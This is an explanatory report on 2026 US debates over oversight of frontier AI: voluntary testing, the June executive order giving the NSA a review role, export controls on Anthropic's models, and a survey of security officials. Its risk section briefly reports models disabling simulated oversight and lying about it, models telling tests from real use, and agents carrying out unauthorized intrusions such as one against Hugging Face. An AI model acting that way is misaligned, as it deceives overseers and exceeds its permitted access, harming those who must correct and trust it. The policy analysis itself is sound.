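# The Push for US Government Guardrails on Frontier AI: Security Officials, Lawmakers and AI Safety Advocates

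## Frontier AI and the federal powers in dispute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, national security officials, lawmakers of both parties and AI safety advocates pressed the US government to oversee these models more closely. Their demands ranged from outside checks on a company's safety tests to a complete halt in development, and many would have required new legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no binding federal statute on frontier AI safety, and the companies that let the government test their models did so voluntarily.

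The national security officials hold or once held posts in defense, intelligence, cybersecurity or homeland security. They can worry about AI without supporting any particular remedy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it a national security issue in a September 2026 interview but argued against a pause, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Lawmakers' positions are just as varied. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters in November only that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to the television station WFTV.

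The advocates are researchers and campaigners mainly concerned about severe harm from advanced AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes two with quite different aims. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, while a new group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop.

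Some people belong to more than one group. In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House and now advises the AI company Anthropic, jointly asked Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that wants stricter oversight. Such spending makes critics suspicious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of scaring people to get rules that suited it. A year later he backed the warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and told them they needed nobody's permission to slow down.

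### What the models are and how they could do harm

A single frontier model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Developers build it through deep learning, feeding a neural network enormous amounts of data and adjusting the strength of its connections until its outputs improve. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights. Most customers never see the weights; they send a request over the internet and receive an answer. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall such an "open-weight" model afterward. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the field small. There is no agreed definition of a frontier model, and each bill or order sets its own.

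The debate in Washington centers on four risks. The best documented is cyberattack. A model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them would let an attacker break into far more systems, including those that hospitals and utilities need to operate. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and AI companies report that criminals and state-linked hackers already use their models. Defenders can use the same models to patch the flaws first. Bengio and colleagues did not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more.

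A model that explains and troubleshoots laboratory work could also help someone without expert training make a pathogen or chemical agent that kills large numbers of people. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Skeptics answer that a novice still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because a realistic trial might breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers mostly test harmless stand-in tasks instead.

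Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A model with an unintended aim could disable its monitors, copy itself to other machines and keep operating inside a power grid or a financial network. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a real loss of control. That judgment is already dated because frontier models have since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, though an intrusion that a developer can still stop is not a full loss of control.

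The remaining risk is theft or copying. A foreign rival that steals the weights, or imitates the model closely enough, gains its dangerous abilities without the cost of developing them and beyond the reach of US rules. A rival can imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had put 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that Defense One (2026) repeated when the White House made a similar charge in April. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless. Distillation also has legitimate uses. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, O'Brien (2026) reports Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution saying that picking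 out the illicit requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

### Agencies and committees

The Commerce Department runs the main AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the department's standards institute, NIST. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides which technologies companies may export, holds the strongest legal power that any agency used on a frontier model in 2026.

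In the fall of 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most of the year's documents use the older name. The change matches a September executive order that told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order applies the new term to the same technologies as before, so the term has little to do with what researchers mean by superintelligence.

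NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center should focus on. The center is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, an odd task for a neutral tester. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the center more money.

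Much of the government's knowledge of hacking lies elsewhere. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, had reportedly used Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from public release in spring 2026 because of its hacking skill, to look for flaws in government software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves and would have to deal with the results of an AI-assisted attack. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, budget cuts had reduced CISA's workforce by about 1,000 employees, or a third; it planned to hire just over 300.

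The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June the director, Sean Cairncross, was quarreling with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over the response to advanced models, although Bessent does not oversee AI testing. In October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to produce recommendations.

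Congress has also divided AI among several committees. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously in April for a bill to identify and punish foreign actors that copy American models. The Senate Banking Committee questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia in December. The Senate Commerce Committee also claims jurisdiction over AI. Senators who lead, or expect to lead, three of the existing committees responded coolly to a November proposal to bring AI under one select committee.

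### One imaginary release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its own engineers use it through the spring, and plans to sell access to the public from June 1. The model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

Under voluntary testing, the company has signed an agreement with CAISI and hands over the model in April. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can test the model's underlying capabilities, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow classified testing. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations this way, some on models the public had never seen. CAISI reports the hacking ability to the company, which doesn't have to fix it. The company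 could ignore the finding, or never sign an agreement, and still legally put the model on sale on June 1. The June 2026 executive order kept testing voluntary.

Under mandatory disclosure, a statute requires a company to file its own test results and safety plans with an agency before June 1 and to report serious incidents afterward. A company that refuses pays a fine but can still release the model. If the duty to disclose begins at release, the government learns nothing about the months in which the company's engineers were already using the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the president could close this gap without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that permits surveys of industry. They say a quarterly survey could cover models that a lab has deployed only internally.

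Under mandatory testing, a company no longer controls who examines its model. It must give the model to CAISI or an independent auditor some weeks before June 1, and a court can penalize it for withholding the model. Without a veto, though, the examiners can only report what they find, and the company may release the model even after reading that it can break into hospital networks. The government does gain time for its defenders to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. In the spring of 2026, some officials favored this arrangement, in which the government gets first access but cannot stop a sale. Any rule that relies on tests also has the same limits as those tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could pass unnoticed.

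A power to block lets the agency act on the result. In May it orders the company not to release the model, and the company must comply or challenge the order in court. If the company released the model anyway, it would face penalties and probably an injunction. The burden is still on the government, so the model goes on sale if officials miss the deadline or cannot prove their case.

Licensing reverses that. The company applies in April but cannot release the model on June 1 unless an official has approved it, so delay now hurts the company. Selling without a license is an offense whether or not the model is dangerous.

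The United States came close to this in June 2026 through an unexpected route, an export control. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its newly released models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone. The control contained no general test of whether a model was safe to sell.

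Its legal basis was doubtful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives an answer never sees the weights or the code, and that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department would probably reply that a rival can use enough answers to rebuild the model's ability, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, which the rules exempt. That comparison fits an ordinary customer well, but it is weaker for a rival that asks millions of questions in order to copy the model.

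Commerce acted alone in imposing the requirement, which took a product off the market worldwide. It withdrew the requirement within weeks, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company. In July a senior Commerce official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

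A halt would apply to the imaginary company before March, because the law would forbid the training itself. Enforcers would have to monitor data centers instead of product launches, and a company that trained in secret would face whatever penalty Congress set. How much a halt covers depends on its wording. Irreplaceable's version would stop this model, while a ban on superintelligence might not. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, thinks a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Clayton objects that other countries would not stop.

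Two further tools apply once the model is on sale. A kill switch lets the developer slow, suspend or shut down the system, and some lawmakers want to require certain companies to maintain one. The switch would help if trouble appeared in July, unless outsiders already had a copy of the weights.

Liability applies after the harm. If a gang used the model in September to shut down a chain of hospitals, the hospitals could sue. If the law imposed a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, a court would decide whether the company had met it, and could enter judgment even if the company refused to take part. No official would have to test or approve anything, and the prospect of damages might make the company more careful in the spring, before the attack. But the hospitals would have to show that the model contributed, and investigators can seldom say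 with confidence what part AI played in an attack. In a catastrophe, the damages could also exceed what the company could pay.

### Washington before April 2026

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Leading companies also agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with a new office in the Commerce Department, the forerunner of CAISI. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group in 2023 that called in technology executives. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did not pass a broad AI law. Donald Trump revoked the Biden order within hours of taking office in January 2025. In a defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to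 set up a team to assess the AI models it buys.

In December 2025 Trump ordered two White House advisers to draft recommendations for a uniform national policy, and the resulting National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence appeared on March 20, 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* observes that the framework asked Congress to legislate, whereas earlier White House papers had set out strategy. It covered seven areas and proposed that federal law override certain state AI laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). National security was among its topics, but much of it concerned other matters, such as children's safety, electricity prices, copyright and censorship. The framework was not binding, and Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in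 *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, note that it warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. Not all Republicans agreed about liability. On March 18 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had circulated a draft bill called the Trump America AI Act, which shared most of the framework's priorities, but the law firm Alston & Bird listed the liability of AI developers among the differences between the two.

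## The June 2026 executive order on testing models before release

On April 7, 2026, less than three weeks after the White House published its legislative framework, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. It was a general-purpose model, but about a month of internal testing had shown that it was exceptionally good at breaking software. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

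A software flaw becomes dangerous once somebody writes an exploit, code that uses it to attack a machine. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the same flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits was close to zero, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. Mythos wrote 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. The researchers also ran both models against about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the damage on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos reached the fifth, full control over what a program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

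*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's testers worried most about Mythos's ability to turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. This was a main reason the company gave the model only to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could patch their systems first. The skill came with general improvements in coding and unsupervised work, and Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, so officials had to expect the same skill from other developers' models. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5 with similar abilities.

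Security officials worried that attackers with such a model could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Even a repair can help an attacker, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic later measured this effect on flaws disclosed in January and February, and Mythos produced its first demonstration attack on the core of Microsoft Windows within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Hospitals and water utilities often take far longer than that to install an update.

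The officials also wanted to use the model themselves. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", but the NSA was using Mythos anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on April 17 to discuss the government's use of the model.

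### From an "FDA drug" to a voluntary review

In late April the National Cyber Director's office met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. The office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test AI before federal, state or local governments used it. One person familiar with the plan said the work began before Mythos appeared. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a split in the administration. National security officials feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack, while economic and technology advisers feared rules that would complicate the release of new products.

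A broader idea surfaced on May 4: Trump might sign an executive order giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale. Executives and officials would design the process together, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and White House staff had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, went further on May 6. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported him saying that the administration was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released to the public after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so Hassett was describing a licensing requirement.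 His role as an economic adviser suggests that the split was not strictly between departments.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was extending its existing testing. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements with the center's predecessor in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that the new agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. CIO Dive reported that by early June NIST had removed the announcement from its website without explanation.

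Within about two weeks of Hassett's remark, the White House had dropped the licensing idea, and officials were planning for the NSA to run classified tests on models that companies volunteered. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models with hacking skills, but he also wanted Commerce involved.

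Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president and reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Tech Policy Press. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico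 report with another explanation, that the top chief executives could not make it to the ceremony.

The leaked draft was mild, given how much alarm it caused. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, and the text explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Sacks worried that the order would set a precedent for a later, compulsory version, and no disclaimer could fully remove that risk. The complaint about delay was stronger, because a company that took part would release its model later than a rival that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so the reviewers might have had several to test at once.

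Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security gain outweighed the drawbacks. They also warned that if the order were canceled, officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case. Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign the order, and Trump's ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had signed a letter calling for mandatory tests.

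### What Trump signed on June 2

Twelve days later Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which kept the draft's title and nearly all of its text. The only significant change shortened the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

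The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests for how well a model can hack. The Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it and work out the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing such models.

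The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials but without needing their agreement. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn how its model scored.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered and then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early, to make critical infrastructure more secure.

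The 30-day period comes before the company gives the model to other trusted partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. Just Security noted that those partners might then have privileged access indefinitely. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on July 1 and to sell it from August 1, government access could begin on June 1, two months before the public gets the model. Thirty days is also a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the company could allow a week, or launch before the evaluators had finished.

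Another part of the order deals with the many software flaws that models like Mythos uncover. When several teams scan the same program, the volunteers who maintain it can receive duplicate reports and false alarms, delaying urgent fixes. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators join voluntarily, and the order imposes binding duties only on the government. CISA must issue directives to civilian federal agencies and help small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools.

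Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the testing plan authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base such a requirement on the plan, but they keep their powers under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, observed that the clause does not mention export controls and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed its export license requirement on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

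The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model would not be covered for being able to help a novice make a pathogen, or for escaping its developer's control. *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two readings of the plan, by Matthew Ferren and Nguyen. Ferren sees it as an attempt to create a window of opportunity in which defenders use a powerful model to repair software before adversaries get anything comparable. He doubts that the window will stay open for long, since researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems.

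Vinh Nguyen thinks the hardest job is deciding which models to cover. A model that looks unremarkable in an isolated test can become a potent weapon once someone connects it to other software and real networks. Dangerous systems will go unreviewed if the definition is too narrow, but too broad a definition will overwhelm the few people qualified to do the testing.

### The unpublished August framework

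The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefings.

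According to officials, a covered model is now a closed one, whose developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. They did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second term could cover risks well beyond hacking, which would make the framework broader than the order. The framework is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only closed models, while the order's text does not exclude open-weight ones.

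Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff, who often use a model internally long before its release. It could also mean government employees, since the order called for protection against insider risks. Either way, a review just before launch comes late, because a model can do harm before then. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model.

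How much testing followed is unclear. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) could not establish that the program was fully operating. Officials had promised the companies a public event in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor. The framework's text was still secret on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It was also secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

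### Objections and replies

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Because the rules are voluntary, the order gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever their tests find. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended this approach at a security conference in August, saying that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. He preferred a flexible structure in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly (Nextgov/FCW, 2026, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*).

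Cairncross is right that technical thresholds become outdated quickly. But the argument is much weaker against a simple legal duty to hand over a model for testing, because that duty would not need rewriting each time models improved. Ferren expects the leading American companies to take part anyway, if only to prevent stricter rules, but that incentive lasts only as long as they believe stricter rules are possible.

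The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote that a company can decline the program but "can't decline the label", which the NSA assigns using a test that outsiders can't see or contest. The NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model unless its developer handed it over, but after release the company would have little recourse, and the label could single it out for an export control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details.

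The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the document. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works. That distinction seems right, because publishing the test questions would help developers train their models to the test and might give attackers ideas, while publishing the review procedure or the criteria for choosing partners would do neither. Secrecy also hurts a voluntary program, since companies that missed the briefing may not know enough to join.

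The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes. The Treasury and CISA formally share in setting the threshold, but the NSA director makes the final decision. The federation proposes having the models assessed by government-funded research centers that take no money from AI developers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would rather put a civilian agency in charge.

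The argument for having the NSA test models is that few other agencies know as much about hacking. But the NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Current and former officials told the New York Times that it was trying out Mythos on American military defenses and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency might therefore be slow to recommend limits on a model it finds useful, which is a good reason to have someone else evaluate the models too.

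The framework excludes open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from Moonshot and Alibaba. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. An unnamed person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, which China does not care about.

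That settles the question for Chinese models but not for American ones. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, Cairncross said the administration wanted the whole world to adopt US open-source AI. If it succeeds, the most widely used American models may be ones the NSA never examined before release. Some open-weight developers were also unhappy with the exclusion because they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The Daily Signal reported on August 5 that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

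Critics also doubted the agencies could do the work. Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the change of course but said it could not undo years of dismantling cyber defenses. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found it "deeply concerning" that the Treasury would lead the clearinghouse, since it specializes in neither AI nor cybersecurity. He blamed the administration's cuts to cybersecurity agencies such as CISA. Ferren suggests the Treasury may be one of the few places with staff to spare, while Frazier and Rozenshtein point to Bessent's outsized influence over AI policy after Mythos.

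The order provides for more cybersecurity hiring, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called AI the most powerful tool yet for strengthening the country's cyber defenses. But AI helps most with finding flaws, which is often easier for defenders than fixing them. School districts and water treatment plants, for example, still need someone to install the patches.

### Pressure without a legal duty

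Some critics thought the order, though formally voluntary, was compulsory in practice. On June 26, two weeks after Commerce imposed the export license on Anthropic, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for the limited launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI released the model generally on July 9, after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

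Both are right that the government influenced when a model reached the public, as OpenAI itself said. It is a reasonable guess, based on the timing, that the company complied because it feared an export control. OpenAI received a request with no stated standard from an administration that had just taken a competitor's product off the market. A real license would have come with published criteria and a decision the company could appeal. The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep some of this power. It asks Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

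The security officials won a federal testing channel. An administration that began by revoking Biden's reporting requirement had now given the NSA a formal part in judging new models and secured the leading developers' agreement to a review. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that a compulsory system would need this kind of benchmark to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A later Congress could attach a legal duty to it. But the order doesn't require developers to submit models or fix what the testers find, and it sets no penalty for staying away.

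Michael Garcia, CISA's associate chief of policy until June, told Sanger and Volz in September that some officials wanted to do more about AI safety, but that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Garcia said that technology executives who heard about a possible new policy had phoned Trump to complain, and that the policy then changed or was dropped. He thought this caused inertia on national security measures that might be badly needed.

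Garcia was still at CISA when Trump canceled the May signing, and reports of that day closely match his description. His quoted remarks did not name the executives or the policies, so it is hard to know how often this happened. In the one case with a detailed public record, the calls preceded a 12-day delay and the loss of two-thirds of the review period, but they did not end the policy. The White House said only that it continued to balance innovation and security. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House's AI task force met six companies on December 3 to set dates for audits and internal controls, and that the subject was again an accord the companies had chosen to sign.

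## What national security professionals say about AI risk and regulation

Michael Garcia described officials' fear of getting ahead of the president only after he left the government. People still in office seldom speak so frankly under their own names. To learn what they think, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran a confidential survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026), which IST published on September 2, reports answers collected between April 30 and July 15 from 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts. The survey had about 70 questions, some of them optional and meant for specialists.

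### The questions and the answers

The survey report paraphrases its questions and does not print the questionnaire, so the wording in this table follows the authors' summaries.

| Question | Open to | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective regulatory approach to AI cyber risks | Cyber section (42 people) | 36% federal baselines plus sector rules; 31% sector-specific standards; 26% mandatory federal requirements across sectors |
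| Whether oversight should come before AI agents reach certain hacking abilities | Cyber section | 85% said it should |
| Confidence that the people running an AI system could rein it in again if it went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace | Cyber section | None highly confident; 28% somewhat; 48% said it depends on implementation; 26% not confident or thought it might be impossible |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Everyone | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
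| Likelihood of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | Everyone | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| How much catastrophic risk society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership | Everyone | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Balance between speed of development and safety | Everyone | 38% balanced; 32% toward safety; 29% toward speed |
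| Most significant gaps in defending against AI threats | Everyone | 59% speed of response; 48% legal and regulatory frameworks; 38% public-private coordination |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, says 93% of respondents favor "mandatory regulations" on AI cyber risks. That figure combines the three answers in the table's first row, which about 39 people chose. Only one of the three options was plainly mandatory, and about 11 people chose it. The question was also about which approach would work best against cyber risks, and a rule on how banks defend themselves would count as a sector-specific standard. Someone could favor such a standard and still oppose any duty on the companies that build frontier models.

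The 85% figure is about oversight coming before AI gains certain abilities. One of these was finding software flaws without human help, faster than experts can. But 92% of those who answered thought existing AI agents could already do this, so by their own account it was too late for oversight to come before that ability.

The survey's loss-of-control figure has been misreported. A median of 33% means that half the respondents put the probability at 33% or higher, but the press release misstates this as 33% of respondents expecting the scenario to occur. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further at the launch event, calling respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. The answers were too scattered to support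 that. It is also unclear how the survey defined loss of control. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the survey report's summary of the question omits that condition. Without it, an AI agent that escaped its restrictions and was shut down an hour later might count.

IST's most quoted result on catastrophe is that 61% of respondents put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. The researchers compared each person's answers to two separate questions, and only 56 of the 111 respondents had given a definite answer to both. Of those 56, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% placed it in the same range. So about 25 people, well short of a majority of the 111, clearly thought the country was running a risk they found unacceptable.

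The questions that all respondents answered show a milder preference for caution. Respondents were almost evenly split between speed and safety, with a gap of three percentage points, or about three people. 74% rated model testing and evaluation four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risk, the highest score of any measure. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

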